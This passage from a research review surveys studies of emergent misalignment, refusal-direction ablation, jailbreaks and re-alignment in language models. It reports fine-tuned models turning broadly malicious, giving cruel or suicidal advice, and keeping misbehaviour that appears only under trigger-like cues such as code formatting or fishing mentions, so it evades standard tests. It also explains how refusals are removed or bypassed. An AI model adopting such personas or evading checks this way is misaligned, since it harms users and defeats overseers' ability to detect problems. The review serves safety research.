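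### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that this narrow solution is harder to reach than a general one, in which the model's behavior changes broadly. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was more efficient and more stable in their tests.

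*Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, a LessWrong post, quotes one of the researchers on a possible reason. To give bad answers only to medical questions, a model needs a kind of gate that recognizes those questions, and the gate will sometimes fail. The training error on an answer is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer, so a few very low probabilities can add a lot of error. Suppose a broadly bad model gives each of 100 bad medical answers in the training data a probability of 0.9. Its total error is about 10.5. A narrowly bad model gives 98 of them a probability of 0.92, but its gate misses the other two, which get 0.001. Its total error is about 22, even though it did better on 98 of the 100 answers.

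If this is right, making the domain easier to recognize should reduce the spread. The post reports that with more obvious hints about the domain, the models stayed misaligned within it but became less misaligned elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. None of the schedules produced a model that learned the data equally well and behaved clearly better in general. They tested only one 32-billion-weight model and one dataset, so a narrower solution might still exist.

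Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen chat model on the same insecure-code examples in two ways. It gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and 0.3% of the time after all the weights were fine-tuned. Within LoRA, misalignment fell from 10.4% with the smallest addition to 1.3% with the largest. They suggest that a small addition has too little room to represent the narrow skill, so training falls back on a character that already writes bad code, while a larger addition has room to build the skill separately.

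This explanation is limited because the pattern did not appear in the same researchers' models with 7 and 14 billion weights. Bad medical advice also made the larger model misaligned about 22% of the time even when the researchers trained all its weights. The data and the training method seem to affect how easy the narrow solution is, so language models don't always change this broadly.

### Villains in web text

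If the characters come from pre-training, researchers should be able to find the kind of text that taught them. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 features that had produced misalignment. The top documents included fan-site descriptions of villains, stories of domination and coercive control, and blog posts full of mockery and cynicism. Some features responded to a tone rather than a particular subject.

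The link is only a correlation. The companies that made these models don't publish their pre-training data, so Vetter and colleagues used a public corpus of web pages instead. They also did not train a model without such documents to see whether the character would disappear.

The researchers did check whether the documents themselves could cause misalignment. They paired each one with a matching question and fine-tuned three models on these pairs. Misalignment stayed below 5%, and the higher rates came with a large share of incoherent answers. They then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these raised misalignment to as much as 10.8%, with only 5% of answers incoherent. Synthetic answers based on randomly chosen documents caused less misalignment (4.0% against 10.4% in the 27-billion-weight Gemma model with the same settings).

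One interpretation from Vetter and colleagues is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. A villainous reply to a user would give the model reason to think the assistant is a villain, whereas a story about a villain would not. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text was responsible. Results from Zhang and colleagues hint that human writing can be enough to cause broad misalignment. They trained models on chemistry answers from Stack Overflow, and the answers that users had voted down produced more misalignment than the popular ones. The popular answers also produced some, which a bad character would not explain.

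### Lost inhibitions

Another explanation is that fine-tuning damages the assistant character instead of strengthening a villainous one. A group that retrained GPT-4o on the insecure code proposed this in a LessWrong post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*. When they asked their model what it would do as ruler of the world, it said it would make kindness mandatory. It also replied to a Muslim user as though it were Muslim itself. They concluded that fine-tuning had broken a "superego" added in post-training, and that the model was reverting to predicting ordinary human text. GPT-4o, as judge, rated the retrained model's answers as much more likely to be human than the original's.

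Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, replied that the group had compared the model only with the original GPT-4o. He said the informative comparison would be with the models trained on secure code or on insecure code requested for educational reasons, which had also lost some coherence but had not become misaligned. The group acknowledged that their account did not explain the secure-code model or the misalignment that followed training on sinister numbers.

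Drake and Eberstadt made a similar comparison inside the network, measuring how far each fine-tuned model had moved back towards its pre-trained version and how far it had moved along the persona direction. All their fine-tuned chat models had drifted back by about the same amount, whether the training code was secure or insecure. Only LoRA training on insecure code moved the models towards the persona. Drift towards the pre-trained state therefore does not distinguish the misaligned models from the others.

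Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether misalignment is just the loss of safety training, using a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. If it were, this model should have been broadly misaligned from the start. Instead, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly of a few specific kinds. It became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice, which made it about as misaligned as the ordinary model. In reinforcement learning, though, o3-mini became substantially more misaligned if it had not had safety training, so safety training does seem to provide some protection.

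OpenAI later found what may be part of that protection. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined the features that became less active after training on bad advice. The one that fell most is associated with clear, practical explanations in the style of ChatGPT. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Suppressing features of this sort in the original model had only a limited ability to make it misaligned, whereas strengthening the villain-like features caused misalignment and suppressing them reduced it.

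Vetter and colleagues saw the same combination in open-weight models, where features for refusal and assistant identity weakened as those for manipulation and sarcasm strengthened. Both accounts therefore seem partly right. Losing the assistant persona makes room for a worse one but is not usually enough to produce malice.

### The prompt and the model's starting point

Two more explanations don't involve a character. One concerns the parts of a prompt that never change, such as a standard opening instruction or the markers around each message. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* explains that models can learn to produce a behaviour only when such a pattern is present. If every training example contains the same markers, the model may learn to behave badly whenever they appear. Because the same markers also surround every test question, the bad behaviour would seem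 to have spread to all subjects.

The helpful-assistant feature makes this account plausible, because it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's message. Drake and Eberstadt's results also depend somewhat on format. Their LoRA model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time in the plain format used in training and 2.1% in the model's usual chat format. But the misalignment persisted in the chat format, and training on good examples with the same markers does not make models misaligned. The account can therefore help explain why a change spreads, but not why the change is for the worse.

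The other account concerns the model's state before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues asked why some questions produce so many more bad answers than others. They recorded a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. These predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. The pre-trained model's answer scores were only weakly related to the misaligned model's, with an average correlation of about 0.3 on larger sets of questions, or roughly 9% of the variation.

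Ordinary data can also strengthen existing faults. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised misalignment to as much as three times its starting level in a model that had no safety training. Nearly all the bad answers were of kinds the model had given before, such as recommending suicide to someone with an everyday problem. This differs from the broad change that follows training on bad advice, and researchers can mistake an old fault for a change in character.

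### Values as one character among many

The persona account fits the adjustable-setting reading best. If it is right, post-training selects one character, with its values, from many, and narrow data can select another. The new character can use the same knowledge, including knowledge of right and wrong. A writer likewise has to know what cruelty is to write a convincing villain. The account gives little support to the idea of a separate moral faculty, because the features that control misalignment include ones for sarcasm, satire and fictional dialogue, which a model needs for much more than moral questions.

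The persona a model adopts can affect its accuracy as well as its values. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, it recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual errors. Steering it towards satire did produce factual errors. A model that scores worse after fine-tuning may therefore have adopted a persona that gets things wrong. That would look like entanglement between values and reasoning even if the model's underlying abilities were intact.

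In one experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights in a small shared part of the network that misaligned models tend to alter. This somewhat reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but it greatly reduced its ability to portray a competent bad character on request (from 9.3 to 3.5 on his measure). Restricting a random part of the weights in the same way did not affect that ability. Having a bad disposition and being able to imagine one may therefore depend on some of the same parts of the network, which is a limited form of the entangled reading.

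The rival accounts differ from the persona account on what fine-tuning changes. If it only removes inhibitions, good conduct is a layer on top of the mixture of human attitudes in the training text, and removing that layer does not select a villainous persona. This would fit Heylighen's view that a model absorbs its basic values from that text. If the behaviour depends on fixed parts of the prompt, one model could have different values in different contexts, and it would be a mistake to speak of it as having a single set of values. If the result for each question depends on how the model represented that question before fine-tuning, then fine-tuning shifts many tendencies by different amounts, which is less like choosing one setting than the persona account suggests.

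Drake and Eberstadt could already detect the persona direction in a Qwen model that had never been through post-training, with a score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. But steering that model along the direction mostly made it incoherent. When they took the same kind of direction from one model and added it to another that had been through post-training, the second model gave coherent misaligned answers at a low rate (2.8%, against about 1.1% for random directions). The bad character seems to predate post-training, but the model may need post-training to play any character consistently in conversation.

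## Does general reasoning really survive?

Most of the evidence that a model keeps its abilities after losing its refusals or good conduct comes from short tests with known answers. But reasoning also includes working through long problems, planning, and weighing uncertain evidence, and a model could get worse at all of these while its scores on short tests hardly changed.

### What a short test can miss

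Small losses in per-step accuracy compound over long chains of reasoning. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 99% of the time, and a change to its weights lowers that to 98%. Its score on one-step questions falls by one point, which few benchmarks could detect. Its chance of getting every step of a 50-step problem right falls from about 60% (0.99⁵⁰) to about 36% (0.98⁵⁰). Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the loss would probably be smaller than this, but still much larger than on one-step questions.

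Knowledge tests also require little reasoning. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much five of Anthropic's Claude models improved when they reasoned before answering. The gain was 1 point on a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge and 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model could therefore lose much of its ability to reason and still do well on the knowledge test.

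In Halloran's results, the measured damage varied widely by test. After he fine-tuned the four-billion-weight Qwen3 chat model to stop refusing, its HellaSwag score was 69.3, against 69.0 before, while its MMLU score fell from 70.6 to 65.8. Its score on the test of following exact instructions fell from 86.8 to 54.7, and the share of its summaries that contained factual errors rose from 34% to 67%. Lermen and colleagues ran two benchmarks, HellaSwag and MMLU. Their model was far larger and they trained it on different data, so it may not have been damaged in the same way, but if it was, those benchmarks would have shown little of the damage.

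### Reasoning models lose more

Deleting the refusal direction did much less harm than fine-tuning in Halloran's tests, but it hurt reasoning models more than chat models. His three chat models lost 0.3% of their scores on average, while their three reasoning counterparts lost 4.0%. The reasoning version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 50.4 to 43.3 on difficult school science questions, although it became slightly better at following instructions.

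Those tests were still short. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, used harder ones on four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion weights. Three of the models learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, learned through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI also trained it to reason about its safety policies before answering. The researchers erased a refusal direction from each model and compared its scores before and after on three benchmarks:

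- AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, with problems that take many steps;
- GPQA Diamond;
- BIG-Bench Extra Hard Mini, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles.

Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. A 20% loss, for example, would take a model from 50 to 40. Arditi and colleagues found much smaller losses in chat models, less than 1% on most of their benchmarks.

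The individual losses are uncertain. The researchers' error bars extend one standard error in each direction, and people usually treat a difference as more than chance only when it is at least about twice its standard error. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. If a model solves half of them on a single attempt at each, its standard error is about 9 points, so a fall from 50 to 40 there could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, and the twelve comparisons were independent, ten or more scores would fall only about 2% of the time. Comparisons that share a model aren't fully independent, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

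Erasing the refusal direction also sometimes stopped the models from finishing their reasoning. The researchers computed this direction in two ways, from the end of the prompt and from the model's written reasoning. Erasing the direction from the end of the prompt raised gpt-oss's rate of unfinished reasoning on a set of harmful requests from 2.4% to 39.9%, and some of this reasoning looped or turned into gibberish. The benchmark scores come from erasing the other direction, which was less disruptive for gpt-oss and raised the rate only to 4.1%.

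Reasoning models may lose more partly because they decide whether to refuse while they reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues had each model write five chains of reasoning for every request, then sampled five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers to the same request in general, so the chain affected whether the model refused. In one of the imitating models, the decision often depended on the opening sentence, and two sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In gpt-oss, the decision developed more gradually. If refusing depends partly on reasoning, an intervention that stops refusals is more likely to disturb other reasoning too.

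The intervention was also less reliable than in chat models. After the researchers erased the direction from the reasoning, Qwen3 and gpt-oss scored only about 0.5 on a 0-to-1 compliance scale, on 24 requests that all four models had always refused. So these models lost some ability but did not fully stop refusing.

Cristofano (2026) argues in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, from tests on five small models, that some of the loss comes from imprecise intervention, not from a link between refusal and ability. The losses that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured are compatible with this, because their study used only directions found by averaging, which Wollschläger and colleagues had already shown to cause more side effects than optimized ones. Running the same hard benchmarks with a more precise direction would show how much of the loss remains.

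### Decisions with no right answer

Even a difficult exam can't measure every change in judgement, because many decisions have no answer that can be marked right or wrong. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested for such changes in decisions about shares. Abliteration is a popular name for deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights. Fafuła compared a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion to altered copies of them that someone else had made and published.

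Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read the same briefs from simulated analysts and the same debate transcript, then predicted whether a company's shares would rise or fall over the coming week. Each of the four models made five decisions per week on each of 60 Polish companies for 18 weeks, or 21,600 decisions in all. The original models never refused this task, so the alteration had no refusals to remove.

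The altered models were more optimistic. The share of upward bets rose by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and by 7.4 points in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła computed these intervals by resampling whole weeks, a cautious choice because decisions made in the same week tend to be similar. A rising market can't explain the difference, since both copies of each model saw the same evidence. In each family, the altered model bet upward more often in 16 of the 18 weeks, and the gap appeared whether the market rose or fell.

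Fafuła chose a task at which the models could hardly do better than chance, so that a stable difference between them would reflect inclination rather than skill. An accuracy score would therefore have been a poor way to detect the change. The altered Gemma model seemed to make more money in weeks when the market rose, but it lost more when the market fell, as expected of a model that bets on a rise more often.

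Failing to follow instructions doesn't explain the shift either. All four models answered in the required format every time, and the two Qwen models scored the same on every other check that Fafuła ran. The altered Gemma model did slightly worse than the original, mainly at naming a concrete price or level that would change its conclusion, which it did in 85% of answers instead of 95%.

Other changes were less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, reported confidence in decisions rose by 0.109 in the altered Qwen model and fell slightly, by 0.008, in the altered Gemma model. About 95% of the original Qwen model's predictions had a time horizon of one week or less, compared with about 55% of the altered model's. Both altered models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" when Fafuła required them to criticize their own decisions, but he chose the list of words only after collecting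 the data, so this result is exploratory. Of his three preregistered hypotheses, only the one about optimism was clearly supported.

The study has one author and tests one task, in Polish, with the model playing one role. A single person made both altered copies, and the exact procedure isn't fully public, so the alterations may have done more than delete one direction. Small technical differences can also produce false findings in this kind of work. Fafuła discarded one set of results after discovering that an altered copy had received a garbled version of the prompt, and an earlier pilot misled him because the two copies stored their weights in different ways.

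If the result holds, it matters more for the models' judgement than for their knowledge. Fafuła suggests that the models may have become more positive or agreeable in general. That would fit Arditi and colleagues' observation that the altered Llama 3 model was less ready to contradict a user, since a fund director who predicts a fall is also giving a kind of negative answer. If so, deleting the refusal direction changes decisions that have nothing to do with harm. Testing this would require decisions outside finance, where an answer can be optimistic without being agreeable, or agreeable without being optimistic.

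### Can a misaligned model still play other characters?

If fine-tuning on narrow bad examples causes emergent misalignment only by selecting a worse character, the model should still be able to play its other characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that this ability also deteriorates.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, and two large Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, and control versions on secure code. They then asked each version to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. Each character rated 30 statements about morality ten times each on a scale from 0 to 5, which gave about 30,000 ratings per version.

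After training on insecure code, the characters gave more extreme ratings. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings before fine-tuning, 73% after insecure code and 48% after secure code. Each character was also less consistent when it rated the same statement again. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as one divided by the average standard deviation of repeated ratings. It fell by an average of 75% after insecure code, the drop you would get if the standard deviation quadrupled. It fell by 60% after secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general rather than from the harmful content. On a second questionnaire, about personality, GPT-4o's consistency fell by 77% after insecure code and 57% after secure code.

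They also looked for a change inside the 235-billion-weight Qwen model. They recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated how many directions the differences between characters occupied, using a measure called the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one of several perpendicular directions. If the variation is equal along two directions (1 and 1), the ratio is 4/2, or 2. If it is nine times as large along one as along the other (9 and 1), the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because the characters then differ mostly along a single direction. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the control's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two models differed by only about half a percentage point. The researchers trained one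 model of each kind, so another training run might give a different result.

"Collapse" seems too strong a word for these findings. After training on insecure code, the average answers of different characters moved further apart, by a mean of 70%, so the models still distinguished between characters, but more crudely. Consistency also fell less when the researchers used gentler settings to train two Qwen models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. It dropped by 38% to 47%, compared with 26% after good medical advice.

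The results still complicate the idea that fine-tuning merely selects a villainous character. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play cruel characters, the models gave low ratings to statements about care and fairness. The insecure-code models, which were given no character to play, mostly rated those values highly and also raised their ratings for loyalty, authority and purity. They look more like models that agree with everything than models that have adopted a villain's morals. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that fine-tuning may both favour a worse character and blur the boundaries between characters.

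Their checks on general ability show that a knowledge test can miss a large loss of coherence. None of the four models scored detectably lower on MMLU after training on insecure code, though a test of 228 questions could easily miss a drop of two or three points. The larger Qwen model scored higher, yet its average coherence on Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions fell from 96.7 to 42.5 out of 100. The other Qwen model's coherence fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after insecure code and to 45.6 after secure code.

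The evidence is clearer for GPT-4o. It kept a coherence score of 95.8 and made no mistakes on 300 simple table lookups, so the change in how it played characters can't come from a general failure to follow instructions. Both kinds of fine-tuning damaged a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so badly that it answered most ordinary questions with code, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

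### What it costs to get round a refusal

People can also get past a model's refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose. This leaves the weights unchanged, so any loss of ability must come from the prompt. Researchers can therefore use jailbreaks to test whether a model's refusal to do a task is linked to its ability to do it.

The difficulty is that nobody can easily grade a harmful answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, solved this by making models refuse harmless questions. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to decline questions about mathematics or biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. They call the share of accuracy that a model loses the jailbreak tax:

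tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If the original model solves 90% of the problems and the jailbroken one solves 45%, the tax is 0.5. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered, so that refusals would not count as mistakes.

A refusal added for an experiment might differ from one the developer built in, so the researchers also reworded school math problems to involve counting bombs or other dangerous things. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these. To make sure the rewording had not made the problems harder, the researchers wrote another version about unicorns and other harmless, unusual things, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that version.

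Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%, while the best ones reduced it little or not at all. The largest losses came from methods that had another model substantially rewrite the request. If teaching a model to refuse mathematics had damaged its mathematical ability, no prompt could have brought its accuracy back, as the best jailbreaks did. The refusal training therefore seems to have kept the model from using the ability without altering it much, at least for refusals that the researchers had added to a finished model.

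Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on more recent models, with 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost 7.7% with its thinking set to the maximum. Many of these jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, and the weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. The loss in accuracy therefore partly measures how well a model handles a distorted question.

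The loss also depended on the task. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and by 12.0% on the test of biology knowledge. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards lost 40% on average. The researchers are cautious about linking the losses to reasoning, because they used only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways, such as question length. But as in the results of Halloran and Yamaguchi and colleagues, tests of knowledge understated the loss on harder tasks.

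### Which models the evidence covers

Most studies that remove refusal from the weights use small models. The largest of Yamaguchi and colleagues' four models had 20 billion weights, and all four date from 2025. Costa and Vicente used much larger models, including one from 2026, Qwen3.5, but they studied misalignment after training on code, not the removal of refusal. Zhu and colleagues' work on Opus 4.6 is the closest thing to evidence on a 2026 frontier model, but they changed only the prompt.

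No one seems to have published measurements of how a 2026 frontier model reasons, plans or makes decisions after refusal has been removed from its weights. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less ability, which gives some support to the claim that ability survives. That trend may not carry over to removing refusal from the weights, because stronger models are better at decoding ciphers, and there is no obvious reason why that skill would protect a network from damage to its weights.

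The table sets out what each study measured, what held and what fell.

| Study and models | Change to the model | What held | What fell or shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halloran: six models, 4 to 14 billion weights | Refusal direction deleted | Short benchmarks in chat versions (0.3% average loss) | Short benchmarks in reasoning versions (4.0% average loss) |
| Halloran: the same six | Fine-tuning to stop refusals | Some multiple-choice scores in some models | Following instructions; accuracy of summaries |
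| Yamaguchi and colleagues: four reasoning models, 7 to 20 billion | Refusal direction erased | Two of twelve scores on hard benchmarks | The other ten, typically by 5% to 30% |
| Fafuła: two models, 26 and 30 billion | Refusal direction deleted | Answer format; nearly all instruction-following | Optimism rose by 12.2 and 7.4 points; confidence moved in opposite directions |
| Costa and Vicente: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, two Qwen models of 235 and 397 billion | Fine-tuning on insecure code | MMLU, with no detectable loss | Nuance and consistency when playing characters; coherence, most of all in the Qwen models |
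| Nikolić and colleagues: Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Jailbreak prompts only | Accuracy with the best jailbreaks | Accuracy in mathematics with the worst, by up to 92% |
| Zhu and colleagues: five Claude models up to Opus 4.6 | Jailbreak prompts only | Most of Opus 4.6's accuracy (7.7% loss) | Haiku 4.5's accuracy (33.1% loss); reasoning more than recall |

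## Are the values erased, or only disconnected from behaviour?

When a model stops refusing or begins to give cruel advice, fine-tuning may have erased its values, so that it can no longer tell a kind act from a cruel one. Or the knowledge may still be there but no longer affect what the model does, as with a person who knows that fraud is wrong and commits it anyway. Counting harmful answers can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have also tested the fine-tuned model's moral judgement, read its activations, and measured how easily the old behaviour comes back.

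### Moral judgement without refusal

The most direct measurements are in Reblitz-Richardson's preprint of September 2026. OLMo-3 judged right and wrong about as well after its refusal direction was ablated (0.73) as before (0.75). The test had only 48 forced-choice scenarios, so the scores differ by one scenario, and a test this short could miss a moderate loss of moral judgement.

OLMo-3's refusal rate started low in that experiment partly because some of the requests were borderline. Reblitz-Richardson also ran the ablation with plainly harmful requests, which OLMo-3 refused more often, and on two other chat models.

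| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Moral judgements correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, 7 billion weights | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

After ablation of the refusal direction, OLMo-3 judged two more scenarios correctly and Qwen three fewer. Both changes are within the range produced by ablating random directions of the same size. Llama judged seven fewer correctly, and it still refused nearly half the requests. Chance is unlikely to explain Llama's drop, because ablating random directions left its score at 74.7% on average, with little variation. Ablating the refusal direction at half strength already lowered Llama's judgement score by 8 points while it still refused 90% of the requests, so in this model the damage to judgement came before the loss of refusal.

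Reblitz-Richardson traced the difference to what refusal depends on in each model. The experiment used pairs of requests with nearly the same wording, one acceptable and one not. While the model processed one request, Reblitz-Richardson copied in activations from the other and measured how far the model's internal signals for refusal and moral judgement moved. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated this with only the part of the activations that lay along a few moral directions, to measure how much of the effect came from moral content.

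In OLMo-3, 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single direction for harm reproduced about a third of the effect on refusal. So refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on whether a request looks harmful and very little on the wider moral content that the model uses to judge it. In Llama, moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of that on judgement. If Llama uses the same content to refuse requests as to judge them, ablating the refusal direction would remove some of the content it uses for judgement.

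The comparison in OLMo-3 uses 42 pairs of requests. Reblitz-Richardson computed only one confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal, −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to tell whether the gap is real. The models also differ in developer, data and training, any of which could explain why Llama is the exception.

OLMo-3's moral understanding was only loosely connected to its behaviour even before any ablation. The model complied with 77% of borderline requests when it recognized their moral content and with 73% when it did not. For this model, the disconnection may be normal rather than a result of tampering.

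Reblitz-Richardson also found that, after the ablation, a simple classifier could still pick out moral content from the activations of all three models with 100% accuracy, including Llama, whose judgement had got worse. This would suggest that Llama kept the information but lost some of its ability to use it. However, the same kind of classifier also scored 100% at all 25 stages of OLMo-3's training that Reblitz-Richardson examined, including early in pre-training, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model can judge a hard case.

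Moral judgement scores also don't measure how easily a prompt can change a model's verdicts. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how models respond to prompts that nudge them towards an answer. On factual questions, models followed nudges towards the correct answer more often than nudges towards a wrong one. On moral questions, they followed both at nearly the same rate, and more capable models were no better at resisting misleading nudges. Asking the models to reason step by step made them follow both kinds of nudge more often. So two models could both score 75% on a neutrally worded test like Reblitz-Richardson's and still differ in how easily a user can change their verdicts.

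### Recognizing harm and helping anyway

There is more evidence that the ability to recognize a harmful request outlasts refusal. Much of it comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose internal measure of harmfulness barely changed when they fine-tuned their chat models to comply. To compute the measure, they averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones at each layer, which gave two centres. They then compared the activations **h** at the last word of a new request with both:

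harmfulness = average over layers of [cos(**h**, harmful centre) − cos(**h**, harmless centre)]

If the cosines average 0.7 and 0.4, the score is 0.3, and the request counts as harmful. A request with a negative score counts as harmless. The researchers built a similar score for refusal from the activations at the end of the prompt.

They used both scores to examine jailbroken models. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal score but often left the harmfulness score high, so the model helped with a request it still represented as harmful. Prompts that argued for the request sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero, which means the model's representation of the request had changed, at least for that conversation. A model can therefore give a harmful answer whether or not it represents the request as harmful.

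The models also accepted some harmful requests without any jailbreak. The harmfulness score classified 93.9% of these as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. This suggests that Llama 2 usually recognized the harm and helped anyway, while failure to recognize harm may explain many of the other two models' lapses.

There are also two reasons for caution about the fine-tuning result. First, the models wrote the training answers themselves while the researchers suppressed refusal, and training a model on its own text may change it less than training it on someone else's. Second, the refusal score barely changed, like the harmfulness score, even though the models had begun to accept harmful requests. Fine-tuning may have altered a later step, where the network turns its internal signals into words. Or the scores may be too coarse to detect what changed, in which case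 the steady harmfulness score is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How quickly good behaviour comes back

If fine-tuning only disconnects a model's values, a little more training should reconnect them. Wang and colleagues tested this on a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code, 2% as many, reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer.

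Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 weight updates. Health advice is unrelated to code or to what to do with absolute power, so the good examples presumably restored a general character, much as the bad ones had replaced it. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 updates. Although it had lost the broad bad character, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues add that their result covers only this type of misalignment, and that light fine-tuning may not correct others.

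Later work found that superficial features of the data can make re-alignment look faster than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also trained it in the reverse order, starting with safe advice. They sampled 400 answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions at regular points during training.

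In the initial results, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they replaced them with safe answers of similar length, the model became misaligned again in the third phase. The initial results therefore don't show that re-alignment makes a model more resistant than it was to begin with.

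It is less clear how much of the fast recovery also disappeared. According to the paper's summary, rapid re-alignment largely vanished after the correction. But the emphasis in the results section is that a re-aligned model could now be misaligned again, and the caption of the relevant graph still describes re-alignment soon after the change in data. The researchers do not give the corrected rates as numbers. They used one model and mainly one subject, though they mention similar trends with medical advice.

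They do not explain why length should matter. Forty long answers may amount to more training than 40 short ones because they contain more words to learn from. The model may also have picked up a long, careful style that kept it from giving blunt bad advice without any change in its values. Length is less of a concern for Wang and colleagues' secure code, which answered the same kinds of programming request as their insecure code and so was probably similar in length. Their health advice differed from code in length, format and tone, and any of these could have helped to shift the model out of its bad character.

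Rao and colleagues also tested their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong sign that they complied more often. The models' disposition had changed enough that they gave bad answers to innocent questions, but their refusals had not changed much, so anyone who measured only refusals would have judged them safe.

### Repairs that hold only in some contexts

A repaired model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three common repairs, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each repair greatly reduced misalignment on the eight ordinary questions. The researchers then asked the same questions with a cue reminiscent of the bad training data.

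Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to repair it by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. After the repair, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When it was told to lay out its answers like code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction. The 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), and they came mainly from two of the questions. The repair therefore removed nearly all of the bad behaviour, but some of it survived.

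The evidence that the values survive is much stronger for models trained on a mixture of good and bad data. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time on prompts that resembled a coding task, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. On other prompts, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with a mix of harmless recipes and fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers to three of them between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time. Its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's, so a check for general damage would not have revealed the problem either.

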